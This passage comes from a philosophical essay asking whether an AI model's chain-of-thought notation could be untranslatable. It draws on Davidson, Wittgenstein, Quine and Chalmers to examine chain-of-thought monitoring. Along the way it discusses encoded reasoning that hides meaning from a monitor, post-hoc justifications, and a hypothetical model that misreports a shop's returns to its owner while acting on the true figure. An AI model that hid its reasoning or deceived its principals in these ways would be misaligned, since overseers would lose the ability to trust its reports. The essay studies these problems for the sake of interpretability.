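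Wang's example is a physician trained in traditional Chinese medicine who says that an excess of yin in the spleen causes a painful spleen. Wang thinks a Western doctor would be unable to see what could make this true or false, so she would have nothing to agree or disagree with. If the core sentences of a theory are all like this, an interpreter can't begin by matching sentences the theorist holds true with sentences she herself holds true.

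A defender of Davidson can reply that critics like Wang have mistaken his target. Davidson was attacking a view he found in Quine and Kuhn, that conceptual schemes differ only if their languages can't be translated into each other. If that kind of untranslatability makes no sense, neither does the view, and it doesn't matter that other people use "conceptual scheme" for something milder. This is probably the better reading of Davidson, who says that "incommensurable" is Kuhn and Feyerabend's word for "not intertranslatable".

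The reply, however, takes the case against untranslatable languages for granted and defends what Davidson infers from it about conceptual schemes. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) attacks the same inference, arguing that Davidson equivocates when he moves from "there are no untranslatable languages" to "there are no alternative conceptual schemes". Someone who wants to read a model's notation doesn't need to settle this dispute, because she only needs to know whether she can translate it.

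In the medical example, Wang states the Chinese physician's claim in English, borrowing only the word "yin." A Western doctor could study how Chinese physicians use the word until she could predict when they would apply it. She might understand the claim well and never accept it. So an interpreter can translate a theory while accepting almost none of its claims, provided she and its users agree about enough other things, such as where the spleen is and who is in pain.

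### People who could never understand

Thomas Nagel made a different objection to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) sets out the argument. Nagel asks us to consider people with a permanent mental age of nine, who will never understand some truths that we understand because they can't acquire the concepts. There could also be beings whose minds are as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a nine-year-old's, and those beings might understand truths that we never will.

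The objection is strong because the nine-year-olds could reason from Davidson's premises themselves. They would conclude that they can make no sense of a truth their own language can't express, but we know many such truths.

Edward thinks Nagel explains why it is natural to believe in such truths but doesn't refute Davidson. Davidson denied them because of Tarski's account of truth, which Nagel never discusses. Edward also defends Davidson with an example. A child who knows how to play chess watches a game in which one player resigns because the other can force checkmate in four moves. The players show him how on the board, using only words he knows, such as "king" and "move". The child still can't follow, and tests show that he never will, except in simple positions. His language can express the explanation even though he can't understand it. So Davidson could agree that superior beings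 know truths we will never grasp, and still hold that our language can express every one of them.

This works for chess because the child already has all the concepts he needs. It is less convincing for Nagel's nine-year-olds, who would lack both the vocabulary of quantum physics and the ability to follow it. It would also be of little use to a monitor, because an English translation that no human could follow would satisfy Davidson but leave the model's notes untranslatable in practice for anyone who wanted to understand them.

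The nine-year-olds also pose a problem for Davidson's conclusion that we could never be in a position to judge that others' concepts are radically different from our own (10). The children can translate much of what adults say about dinner and the weather. They hear the same adults use the same grammar to talk about electrons, and they see the adults build radios that work. Every attempt to teach the children the physics fails. The children would have good reason to believe that the adults' physics is meaningful and that they will never be able to translate it.

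They would have no reason to believe that *nobody* could, since the adults understand one another. Sankey's linguist also understands Alien. Both examples show that a language can be inaccessible to some people, but in each, someone else has learned it.

### No such language, or no way to recognise one?

People might conclude from Davidson's argument that no language is untranslatable, or only that we could never have good grounds for calling something both a language and untranslatable. His own summary is closer to the weaker claim, since he writes that "we could not be in a position to judge" that others differ radically from us.

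We don't usually infer that something can't exist just because we could never detect it. There may be stars, for example, whose light will never reach us. Sankey accuses Davidson of inferring that an untranslatable language can't exist because we could never recognise one, and of relying on verificationism, the doctrine that a claim has meaning only if we could in some way check it. Sankey distinguishes what it takes to be a language from what it takes to recognise one. We can at least partly describe an untranslatable language as one that organises the world differently from ours, even if nobody could ever confirm that anything fits the description.

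Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, identifies a premise from Davidson's other writings that would complete his argument. Davidson held that there is nothing more to what speakers mean than a suitably equipped interpreter could find out, and that a language must be publicly available to be a language at all. If every interpreter must also rely on charity, then anything that can't be interpreted charitably isn't a language.

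This makes the charge of verificationism partly unfair, because Davidson needs to hold only that meaning must be discoverable, and he can still believe in undetectable stars. But anyone who thinks untranslatable languages are possible will reject the premise, and the 1974 paper does little to support it. The premise also concerns a fully informed interpreter, who might be far more capable than any human, so even if we accept it, a language could still be untranslatable in practice for all of us.

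Without the extra premise, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion, and even that needs qualifying. Sankey observes that people recognise codes before they break them and dead languages before they can read them. An archaeologist may be quite sure that a clay tablet carries writing because of how its signs repeat and where she found it. So we can have grounds for calling something a language without having translated any of it. But she has no reason to think the tablet is untranslatable in principle, since more tablets or a bilingual inscription might turn up. Davidson's weaker conclusion holds if it means that the evidence of interpretation alone couldn't give us grounds for thinking both that something is a language and that it is untranslatable. An independent argument about the limits of interpreters might still give us grounds for thinking it untranslatable.

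### What success at hard problems shows

The archaeologist knows that people made the tablet and that people use language. We don't have that assurance about a model's strange marks, so it matters whether other evidence suggests they are part of its reasoning.

Davidson didn't consider whether solving hard problems could count as evidence of reasoning before anyone had interpreted the steps. Eklund's *AI and Alien Languages* treats AI systems as potentially very different language users from humans. Elsewhere, Eklund imagines an explorer who reports that the inhabitants of a distant planet get around their environment as well as we do and have successful science. Without translating a word, the explorer could see that their bridges stay up, but she might misjudge their aims and mistake a monument for a bridge. Judging a model's success takes much less guesswork, because its developers set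 the task and can check the answer.

Suppose a model proves hard theorems after writing pages of unreadable marks, and a program confirms that the proofs are correct. The model solves 80 out of 100 problems. It solves only 5 when experimenters delete the marks, and 6 when they replace them with random marks of the same length. The model's success therefore depends on which marks it writes, not only on how many.

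The marks might still mean nothing, like a song that a mathematician needs to hear to think well. To test this, the experimenters could move marks from one problem to another. If marks written for one theorem help just as much with every other theorem, they resemble the song. If they help only with their own theorem, and changing an early mark leads to a specific mistake later, they carry information about the problem.

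The symbols in a reasoning system's notation need not be sentences. The beads on an abacus carry a number from one step of a sum to the next, and moving one bead produces a predictable wrong answer. But a row of beads doesn't assert anything that could be true or false. Davidson's argument about languages and truth therefore doesn't apply to the beads, even though we can put their content into words by saying which number they stand for. A model's notation, especially one made of activations, could be more like an abacus than a language.

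To show that the strings are sentences, the experimenters would need to find more structure. They might find that a mark makes the same contribution wherever it appears, and that the model correctly uses combinations it has never produced before. They might also find pairs of strings that behave like contradictory statements, with the model rechecking its work whenever it has written both. They could discover some of this before they knew what any of the strings were about.

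Findings like these would be good grounds for calling the process reasoning, in the ordinary sense of getting from a problem to an answer through steps that depend on one another. Success alone would be weaker evidence, since the model might have recalled the proof from its training data. But researchers could show that the model solves new problems, and that its answers depend on the marks in these structured ways, without translating the marks. If they showed both, the failure of every attempt at translation wouldn't be enough reason to dismiss the marks as noise.

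Davidson could answer that this is still success by our standards. We understand the theorem and can follow the proof, so we share a great deal with the model, and our failure to translate its notation is only local, which he always allowed. That seems right, but a local failure may be enough to defeat a monitor, because a model could do the steps that matter in notation nobody can read and then explain its answer in perfect English.

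The same experiments would not support the claim that the notation is untranslatable, and would probably count against it. Anyone who learns how a mark affects the proof learns something about what it is for. If swapping one mark for another regularly makes the model treat a number as odd instead of even, the experimenters already have a reasonable guess at what the marks mean.

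## Could a notation have meaning for its user alone?

Davidson argued that we can make no sense of a language that completely resists translation. Ludwig Wittgenstein had earlier asked whether a person could have a language that nobody else could possibly understand. He concluded that the words of such a language would mean nothing even to the person who used them. His argument, known as the private language argument, appears in sections 243 to 315 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953).

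A model both writes and reads its chain of thought, which raises the question of whether the words could mean something to the model alone.

### Codes and private languages

Wittgenstein accepted that people can write in secret codes. Samuel Pepys used one in parts of his seventeenth-century diary (Law 2025, *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*), and other people eventually read it. This kind of privacy is accidental, because others could learn the code even if only one person happens to know it.

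He also accepted that people might talk only to themselves. He imagined a tribe who speak only in monologue, commenting on whatever they are doing, and thought that an explorer who watched and listened might manage to translate their speech. The explorer could then predict their actions, because he would hear them making decisions. Chain-of-thought monitoring has a very similar aim.

The language Wittgenstein attacked is necessarily private. Its words refer to the speaker's immediate sensations, which supposedly nobody else can know, so nobody else could learn what the words mean.

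### The diary entry "S"

Suppose I want to keep a diary of a certain sensation, and I write "S" on every day I have it. I can't define "S" in ordinary words, because then other people could understand it. So I try to fix what "S" means by concentrating on the sensation while I write the sign.

A week later I have a sensation and believe that it is S again. My only way to check whether I am right is my own impression. In Wittgenstein's words, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and he took this to mean that we can't talk about being right here.

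The difficulty is whether I ever gave "S" a meaning that I could now remember or forget. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* rejects the reading that the problem is just that I might have forgotten what S felt like, since people can also forget what public words mean, and that doesn't make those words meaningless. If "S" means whatever I am feeling now, then "this is S" can't be false, and it carries no information. If it means the sensation that I named last week, I am assuming that the naming worked, which is what I have to show. Wittgenstein compared relying on memory here to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports were true.

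The naming might fail because concentrating on something doesn't settle which feature of it I am naming. If I point at a pencil and say "tove", I could mean pencils, the colour yellow or wooden things. Other words normally settle this. But someone inventing a language from nothing has no other words, so it is unclear whether "S" covers only this itch, all itches or every unpleasant feeling.

Wittgenstein then gives "S" a use. Suppose I discover that whenever I have the sensation, an instrument shows that my blood pressure has risen. I can now report my blood pressure without the instrument, and other people can check my reports. It no longer matters whether I recognise the sensation correctly, because my reports would be just as useful if I got it wrong every time. The sign now has a meaning, something like "my blood pressure is rising", that anyone can learn.

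### Does a word need a check?

Law examines three interpretations of the argument and thinks they all fail. On one of them, a sign has no correct use unless its user can check that he is using it correctly. Law replies with the case of a prisoner in solitary confinement who writes "!" in his diary on days when he sees a rat. Weeks later, he begins to wonder whether "!" stands for a day with a rat or a day without one. He wrote down no key and has nobody to ask. But if he goes on using "!" for rats, he is still using it correctly. Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, also thinks that languages that are private only by accident count against the diary argument.

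A defender of Wittgenstein can reply that whether rats are in the cell doesn't depend on what the prisoner thinks. A hidden camera would show whether he had used "!" consistently, even though he can't check this himself. There is no such independent check on the diarist's sensation. This seems a good answer to the rat example, but it doesn't prove that a sensation can't supply its own standard. Law points out that we recognise a red flower as red without comparing it to a sample, and sees no reason why the diarist couldn't recognise S in the same way.

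### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke, an American philosopher, found a more general problem in the same book. Suppose that you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and somebody asks you for 68 + 57. You say 125. A sceptic replies that you should have said 5, because by "plus" you have always meant quus:

> x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All your past answers fit this rule as well as they fit addition. The sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

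The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out Kripke's objections to a reply you might give, that you were always disposed to say 125. Some numbers are too long for you to add in a lifetime, so your finite dispositions also fit a rule that differs from addition only for those numbers. You may also be disposed to make mistakes. If your dispositions determined what you meant, someone who regularly forgot to carry a digit would be following some other rule perfectly. And a disposition is only a fact about what you would say, whereas what you mean by "plus" is supposed to settle what you *should* say.

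Kripke's Wittgenstein concedes that there is no such fact about you. Other people are still justified in saying that you mean plus if your answers agree with theirs in enough cases, and they can correct you when you go wrong. A private language is ruled out because someone considered in isolation has nobody to correct him, so whatever he is inclined to say counts as right.

On this view, a model considered in isolation can't mean anything by its notation. But Kripke allows us to say that a man alone on an island follows rules, as long as we apply our own community's tests to him. A reader who tests what "zum" means does the same for a model. A notation that could never pass any such test would be meaningless on Kripke's view, so it wouldn't be an example of untranslatable meaning. His puzzle about plus applies to English as much as to a model's marks, so it gives us no special reason to doubt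 that the marks have meaning.

### Crusoe's cube

A community may not help much against the sceptic. Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, points out that everyone's past answers combined are still finite, and still fit some rule other than addition. Agreement doesn't make an answer right either. If everybody else suddenly started saying that 68 + 57 = 5, you would still be right to say 125. Blackburn compares the members of a community to a single person at different times. If people may treat one another as following the same rule when their answers agree, a solitary person may treat his past self in the same way. The Wittgenstein commentators Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker likewise thought that following a rule requires many occasions but doesn't require more than one person.

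Blackburn borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man who has lived alone on an island since birth finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it. Perhaps he draws some rough diagrams and can't solve the cube without them. It's hard to deny that he is following rules. If he copies a diagram wrongly, the cube stays jumbled, even if the copy looks right to him.

Even the sensation diarist might find a standard of his own by looking for patterns in his entries. *Private Languages and Private Theorists* (2004) develops this suggestion from Blackburn. Suppose that in the diarist's experience one kind of sensation, A, has always been followed by another, B, and that he then writes A B A B A A A B. The only single change that would restore the pattern is making the sixth entry B, so he has a reason to think he got that entry wrong. The philosopher Crispin Wright had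 objected that useful patterns would be very rare, and put the odds at one in 8,192 for a diarist with four kinds of sensation. But his calculation left out patterns that depend on the order of the entries.

Philosophers still dispute whether the diarist can rescue "S" in this way. The man with the cube is in a much stronger position, because anyone can inspect the cube.

### A model's notes to itself

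A model that writes notes while solving a problem is more like the man with the cube than like the diarist. Suppose a model adds numbers one column at a time and writes "ruk" whenever a column comes to ten or more. For 47 + 38, it adds 7 and 8, writes "5 ruk", and then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, so its answer is 85. If experimenters delete "ruk" and rerun the model from that point, it answers 75. If they insert "ruk" while the model is working out 34 + 54, it answers 98 instead of 88.

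"Ruk" evidently marks a one to be carried in the next step. Whether the model uses it correctly doesn't depend on how things seem to the model. If the model writes "ruk" after a column that adds up to 8, anyone who can add can see the mistake. "Ruk" would still mark the carry even if the model couldn't say what it means, as o3 couldn't with its own odd words.

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about signals that AI agents invent among themselves. The agents start without a shared language, and the reward for completing a task supplies the public standard that Wittgenstein asked for. A single model writing notes for its own later steps can meet the same standard, since its notes also affect whether it gets the right answer.

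A notation might occur in only one trace, which would be a difficulty if meaning requires repeated use. But experimenters can create more occasions for its use by restarting the model from the same point a thousand times, with small changes to the problem.

### Saying and meaning

A researcher who studies faults in chains of thought has compared some of them with Wittgenstein's examples. The comparison works best for encoded reasoning, in which a model uses ordinary words in a hidden sense. Wittgenstein noted that someone could say "a b c d" and mean that the weather is fine, but only if "a b c d" had an established use of that kind. Similarly, if a model writes "climb" for "rob" and "tower" for "bank", it must do so with some regularity or its later steps couldn't rely on the code. Researchers can look for the code by replacing "climb" with "mount" and "tower" with "steeple" and checking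 whether the answer changes. This test isn't conclusive, because a paraphrase can lose information even when there is no code, and a model might treat "mount" as another word for "rob".

The comparison is weaker for post-hoc reasoning, in which a model settles on an answer and then writes a justification that played no part in reaching it. The researcher likens this to saying words without meaning them, and suggests deleting the justification to see whether the answer changes. This is a sensible test of whether the justification affected the answer, and it fits Wittgenstein's remark that a wheel isn't part of a machine if turning it moves nothing else. But it doesn't test for meaning. A driver who explains afterwards why she took the coast road may mean every word, even though the explanation didn't influence her choice. Similarly, a post-hoc justification can be in clear English that any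 monitor can translate and still be useless as an account of how the model reached its answer.

### What an effect leaves open

A mark can also have an effect without having a meaning. Blackburn describes two physically identical calculators. The makers of the first wanted it to add, but a fault in the hardware makes it give strange answers to some sums. The makers of the second wanted exactly those answers. The first calculator makes mistakes and the second doesn't, although every key has the same effect on both. So the effects alone don't determine what counts as a mistake.

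With "ruk", the task supplies the missing standard, because training rewarded the model for correct sums and its users want them. Other tasks don't supply one as clearly. Suppose a model that gives career advice sometimes writes "pell" to itself, and its replies are gentler afterwards. Deleting the word could show that it causes the gentleness, but not whether it means that the user is upset or is just a switch with no meaning. To find out, a reader would have to look at when the model writes "pell" and whether the model drops the gentle tone after learning that the user was joking.

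*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) defends the stricter view that meaning belongs to shared social practices, not to internal states. Someone who holds this view could accept all the experimenters' findings about "ruk" and still deny that it is a word. But the experimenters could explain in English what "ruk" contributes to the sum, and a monitor needs that explanation whether or not we call it a translation.

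These experiments suggest that a model's working notation is private only in the way that Pepys's diary was. If a mark affects later steps, somebody with access to the model can in principle study how. The most plausible exception would be a mark for one of the model's own experiences, if it has any. On Wittgenstein's view, such a mark couldn't have a private meaning, though perhaps it could if Law is right. Even then, researchers could study how the mark affected the model's answers, just as others could study the blood pressure reports of Wittgenstein's diarist.

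Accidental privacy can still be very hard to overcome, and Wittgenstein's argument doesn't guarantee that humans can do it. He ruled out a language that only one user could understand, but his argument allows a language that many AI systems could learn and no human could. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) discusses two AI agents that develop a protocol opaque to outsiders. It argues that the pair form their own community, with success at their task as the public standard. If so, their protocol would not be a private language in Wittgenstein's sense, even if no human ever learned to read it.

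## Could several conflicting translations fit the evidence equally well?

Two outsiders could each learn to read a notation in a way that works, then discover that their readings disagree. The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that this could happen with any language without either reader being wrong. Under his thesis of the indeterminacy of translation, conflicting translations can fit all possible evidence, and no fact makes one of them right. This differs from untranslatability because the notation would have more than one translation rather than none.

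### Gavagai

Quine's linguist knows nothing of the speaker's language. When the speaker says "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, she writes "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess. Once she has worked out which sounds mean yes and no, she can test the guess by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker says yes to a rabbit of another colour and no to an owl.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* adds a second linguist, who suspects that these people don't think in terms of whole objects. He translates "Gavagai" as "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part". Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an ear still attached to it, so every yes or no answer that supports her translation also supports his. The same answers equally support "Lo, a rabbit time-slice", meaning a brief stage in a rabbit's life.

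The translator could point to the rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes seems to favour whole rabbits. But she has to translate the speaker's word for "same" before she can ask, and a rival translator can render it as "belongs to the same animal as". The answer then fits rabbit-parts as well. Quine thought a translator could always make such adjustments elsewhere in the language.

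### Missing evidence and missing facts

Scientists often have evidence that fits several theories. If a sealed box rattles, it might contain a coin or a button. The evidence underdetermines the answer, but there is a fact about what the box contains, even if nobody ever opens it. Quine's claim about translation is stronger. He thought that when two linguists' translations conflict but fit all the evidence equally well, there is no fact about which one is right.

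Quine's reason was a form of physicalism. He held that either the physical facts settle the facts about a subject or there are no such facts. For example, the average kinetic energy of a gas's molecules settles its temperature. For meaning, he thought the relevant physical facts were how speakers are disposed to behave. He saw nothing in meaning "beyond what is to be gleaned from overt behavior in observable circumstances". On this view, if two translations fit all of a speaker's dispositions, no further fact could make one correct and the other wrong.

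If a notation is untranslatable only because there is too little evidence so far, its translation is underdetermined. Ten traces may not show whether "zum" means "doubtful" or "wrong", but a few hundred might. If Quine is right, some disagreements between translators would remain no matter how many traces they had.

### Six schemes for three objects

Hilary Putnam gave a more mechanical way to produce rival interpretations. Suppose a world contains only a cat, a mat and a cherry, which its inhabitants call Nana, Matty and Cherie. The cat is on the mat, and the mat and the cherry are red. Now replace the cat with the mat, the mat with the cherry, and the cherry with the cat, and change what every word applies to accordingly:

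| Expression | Usual scheme | Permuted scheme |
|---|---|---|
| "Nana" | the cat | the mat |
| "Matty" | the mat | the cherry |
| "Cherie" | the cherry | the cat |
| "is a cat" | the cat | the mat |
| "is red" | the mat, the cherry | the cherry, the cat |
| "is on" | the cat to the mat | the mat to the cherry |

"Nana is a cat" is true on both schemes. On the permuted scheme, "Nana" refers to the mat, and "is a cat" applies only to the mat. "Nana is red" and "Cherie is on Nana" are false on both.

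This works for every sentence. If a name used to refer to *a*, it now refers to π(*a*), where π is the permutation, and if a predicate used to apply to *x*, it now applies to π(*x*). So the predicate applies to the name's referent under the new scheme exactly when it did under the old one. Words like "not" and "every" make no difference, because π only rearranges the same three objects. Three objects have 3! = 6 orderings, so there are six schemes, including the usual one, and ten objects would give 3,628,800.

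Watching the world change doesn't help us choose between the schemes either. We can define "is on" in the permuted scheme so that it holds between two objects exactly when the object the first replaced is on the object the second replaced. If the cat gets off the mat, "Nana is on Matty" becomes false on both schemes.

As PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* explains, Putnam used the threat that our words have no definite reference to argue against metaphysical realism, the view that even an ideal theory of the world could be false. He did not himself believe that our words lack definite reference.

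Permutation is also less of a threat to a monitor than it looks, because the two schemes agree about when each whole sentence is true, even though they disagree about what "Nana" refers to. Someone who worked through the permuted definitions would still learn from "Nana is on Matty" that the cat is on the mat. Translations that give whole sentences different meanings are a greater threat, and Quine thought these were possible too. Two conflicting theories of physics might both fit all possible observations. A translator who had translated every foreign report of an observation could then attribute either theory to the foreign physicists.

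### Causes and natural properties

An obvious reply to Putnam is that "Nana" refers to the cat because the cat, not the mat, led people to use the name. Putnam answered that this is "just more theory". We can reinterpret the word "cause" along with all the others, so the sentence "names refer to what causes their use" is also true on the permuted scheme.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that this misunderstands the constraint. If names must refer to what causes their use, an interpretation has to satisfy that rule, not just make the sentence stating it come out true. A scheme on which "Nana" refers to the mat breaks the rule, however it reinterprets the word "cause". This answer seems decisive, although it doesn't establish which constraint is the right one.

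Lewis himself preferred a constraint based on natural properties. Most of the things and classes we could pick out are jumbles, like the object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. A few follow real similarities in nature. Lewis proposed that the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making our theories true and giving our words natural things to refer to. On the permuted scheme, "is a cat" applies to whatever has replaced a cat in an arbitrary reshuffle, which is a very unnatural property. Williams (2007) considers this the best reply for philosophers who think the best interpretation of a language determines what its words mean.

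Neither reply helps much with gavagai. Whenever a rabbit helps cause the speaker's words, its attached parts do too, and Lewis conceded in a footnote that rabbit-parts seem "only a little, if any, less eligible than rabbits themselves". He was content with moderate indeterminacy, in which the rival interpretations have a lot in common. His example, from the philosopher Hartry Field, is Newton's word "mass". Einstein's physics distinguishes two quantities that Newton did not, and the word may fit both about equally well.

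### Does access to a model's mechanism settle it?

Quine's linguist could use only behaviour, whereas Lewis's interpreter had every physical fact about Karl. Chalmers calls the equivalent for a model computational interpretation. It starts from the model's structure, weights (the numbers that training adjusts), activations, inputs, outputs and history.

This gives Quine's critics a good objection. Inner workings are physical facts too, so by his own physicalism they might make one translation right. If a speaker's brain kept one running record for each rabbit and none for each ear, we would have a reason to prefer "rabbit" that doesn't depend on the speaker's answers. But we still have to decide what counts as a record of a rabbit, and experiments on neural networks suggest this can be difficult even with complete access to the network's inner workings.

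Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network could do this in several ways. For example, it might check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it might check separately for "only the first" and "only the second" and accept either. The researchers could examine every part of the network, so any ambiguity they found couldn't be due to missing evidence. They found 85 different subnetworks that each did the whole job perfectly, and on average about 536 ways to read each one as a series of logical steps. They also started from two candidate algorithms and intervened on the network to test them, and both algorithms predicted its responses perfectly.

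These were toy networks, and the number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once. The problem might be less severe in large language models. Still, Méloux and colleagues are right that somebody would have to show why it disappears in larger models.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the mapping between an algorithm's steps and a network's activations can be as complicated as we like, then under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that can do the task. In their experiments, they could even match an algorithm to networks that couldn't do the task. They used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With a complicated enough mapping, the algorithm matched language models with random weights,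 which had learned nothing. The match evidently came from the mapping, much as a translator with an elaborate enough phrasebook could find the same message in almost any text.

Two further requirements helped to rule out such mappings. When the researchers allowed only linear mappings, which are much simpler, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. And when they tested a complicated mapping on names they hadn't used to fit it, it did badly.

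Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop the second requirement. They accept that even a contrived mapping correctly describes how to control the network, and doubt we could ask for more if we only wanted to explain one fixed behaviour. But we nearly always want to know what a system will do next. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match in the same way that two faces do. If she has one general method for judging sameness, she should also cope when we replace the faces with arrows. An explanation that predicts this is better than one that covers only the faces.

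Preferring simple mappings resembles Lewis's preference for natural properties and has a similar weakness. Sutter and colleagues find linear mappings intuitively more revealing but admit that they can't justify this formally. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more hopeful in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that networks contain explanations that researchers can extract, in which case there would be a definite answer to how well a proposed explanation fits. However, they think the success of this research depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

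Access to a system's mechanism can therefore rule out translations that fit all of its behaviour, which the kind of evidence Quine allowed could not do. But we would still have to choose the standards for a good translation, and nobody has shown that the best standards would always leave exactly one translation.

### Logging beliefs and goals

Chalmers wants to use this kind of evidence for what he calls propositional interpretability, explaining an AI system in terms of its attitudes (such as belief and desire) towards propositions (such as that it is raining). Knowing which concepts are active in a model isn't enough. If the concepts for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. And if it represents that a war has broken out, it matters a great deal whether it believes this or wants it.

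Chalmers's long-term aim is thought logging, a system that would record a model's important attitudes as they occur. In his example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A complete log would probably be infinite, since anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, and so on. He suggests recording only the judgments that are active at the time, or the most significant ones.

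*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference paper, raises Quine's problem against this plan. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires might make equally good sense of an agent's behaviour and internal organisation. If so, there may be no single sequence of attitudes to recover, and the log's contents will depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The paper concludes that we must either give up the view that the best interpretation fixes a system's attitudes, or find constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

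Chalmers can take the first option, because his project doesn't depend on that view. He can appeal to information principles as well as use principles. But he says that theories based on use "often leave many indeterminacies", and that those based on information work less well for abstract concepts. An intention to mislead is fairly abstract, so the objection has some force in the case where a monitor would most want a definite answer.

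### A lie or a mistake?

Suppose a model writes monthly reports for a shop owner. Customers returned 200 items in April and 280 in May. The model's notes for May contain the line "returns dorr 200", and its report says customers returned 200 items in May.

One translator reads the line as "tell the owner that returns were 200", which would mean that the model had the correct figure and intended to mislead the owner. Another reads it as "returns were 200", which would mean that the model had looked at the wrong month and made an honest mistake. Both translations predict exactly the report the owner received.

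The translators could ask the model to book storage for the returned goods. If it books space for 280 items, it is relying on the true figure, which supports the translation on which it lied. The other translator could save his translation by supposing that the model books extra space. But if the model also budgets for 280 refunds and schedules enough staff to unpack 280 parcels, he will need a separate explanation for each.

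If it books space for 200, that favours the mistake, but less strongly, because a model trying to mislead the owner might also book too little storage if the owner would see the booking. A carefully deceptive model behaves like a mistaken one wherever it expects somebody to check. To tell the two apart by behaviour, the testers need a situation in which the model expects no check, but a capable model may recognise the test. The testers could also look for an internal state that encodes the figure 280 and edit it to see whether this changes what the model tells the owner.

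These translations disagree about what the model would do if it thought nobody was looking. The difference is real even if the testers never manage to create that situation. This is underdetermination, and an investigator with only the transcripts might never be able to tell which translation is correct.

Quine's stronger claim requires a "mistake" translation that agrees with the "lie" translation about every possible situation and every internal state. Somebody could contrive one, perhaps by saying that the model honestly believes the figure is 280 when dealing with storage, refunds and staffing, and 200 when talking to the owner. The translation would also have to predict that the model steers the owner away from any invoice that shows the true figure. But a model that does all this seems to be trying to mislead the owner, even under the "mistake" translation. Lewis could say that the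 "lie" translation is still correct because it is much less contrived, and Quine could say that there is no fact of the matter. A monitor doesn't need to settle this, because anyone who fully understood either translation would take the same precautions.

The wording would still matter in a log, because "honest mistake" would reassure most readers. The better entry is the one that lets readers predict the model's behaviour by taking its words in their ordinary sense.

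Inconsistent models are a more realistic source of indeterminacy. Suppose the model relies on 280 when asked about storage in one prompt, and on 200 when asked the same thing in a slightly different prompt. Chalmers suggests that a model that varies like this may have no stable belief, only something like beliefs relative to a context. There might then be no fact about whether it believed the true figure when it wrote the report, and so no fact about whether it lied. Either log entry would be too definite, and a record of which figure the model relied on in which circumstances would be more accurate.

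## Could a system have concepts that human languages lack?

The two translations of "returns dorr 200" conflicted, but both used ideas we already have, such as lying and making a mistake. A model might also use an idea that no human has ever had. Whether that would make its notation untranslatable depends on what we would be missing.

### Three gaps

Sometimes we lack only a word, as modern English does for *gesælig*, and a phrase will do instead.

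Sometimes we lack the concept too. If you have never played chess, being told that a fork is a move that attacks two pieces at once won't help much until you know how pieces move and capture. After a few lessons, you can use the word as well as anyone.

There might also be concepts that a learner could never acquire, even with the best teaching, just as Nagel's people with a permanent mental age of nine could never learn quantum physics. Only this gap could make a notation untranslatable in principle, and only if no possible interpreter, human or otherwise, could acquire the concepts. A reader baffled by a model's notes can't tell from that alone which of these gaps she is facing.

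### Cappelen and Dever on alien content

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that AI systems could have contents that we lack. The content of a word or an internal state is what it means or represents.

Suppose people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed medical records, weather data, crime reports and other data into a data-mining program. It identifies a crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, which would only need a name. But it might cut across all our categories, and we would struggle even to say what sort of thing it was.

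We would at least know that the program was sorting things by whether they have the factor, and we might learn the category from examples. We would not have that help in Cappelen and Dever's other example, a map-making program that is free to redesign its own maps. The program might adopt strange geometries and use symbols that mix distance, time and politics. They think its maps could eventually be "wholly incomprehensible to us".

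They suggest two ways of dealing with alien content. One is to find a content of our own that plays a similar role. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so they don't have quite the same content, but someone who takes one to mean the other will usually understand well enough.

The other option is to adopt the system's content as our own. We could introduce the word "gloobish" and stipulate that it means "has the feature that the AI picks out when its red light flashes". This is easy, but we learn no more from it than from stipulating that "marinade" means whatever the model means by it. Cappelen and Dever would prefer "gloobish" to mean the feature itself. A patient can do something similar by using "arthritis" to mean what doctors mean by it. But the patient may know very little about arthritis, so borrowing a meaning this way doesn't guarantee the understanding a reader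 wants from a translation.

The data-mining example therefore describes only a missing concept. Cappelen and Dever stipulate that our language has no term that matches the program's category, but they don't argue that nobody could learn one. They also conclude that we can find ways to communicate with AI systems even if the systems' contents are alien.

### Could different facts fix a machine's meanings?

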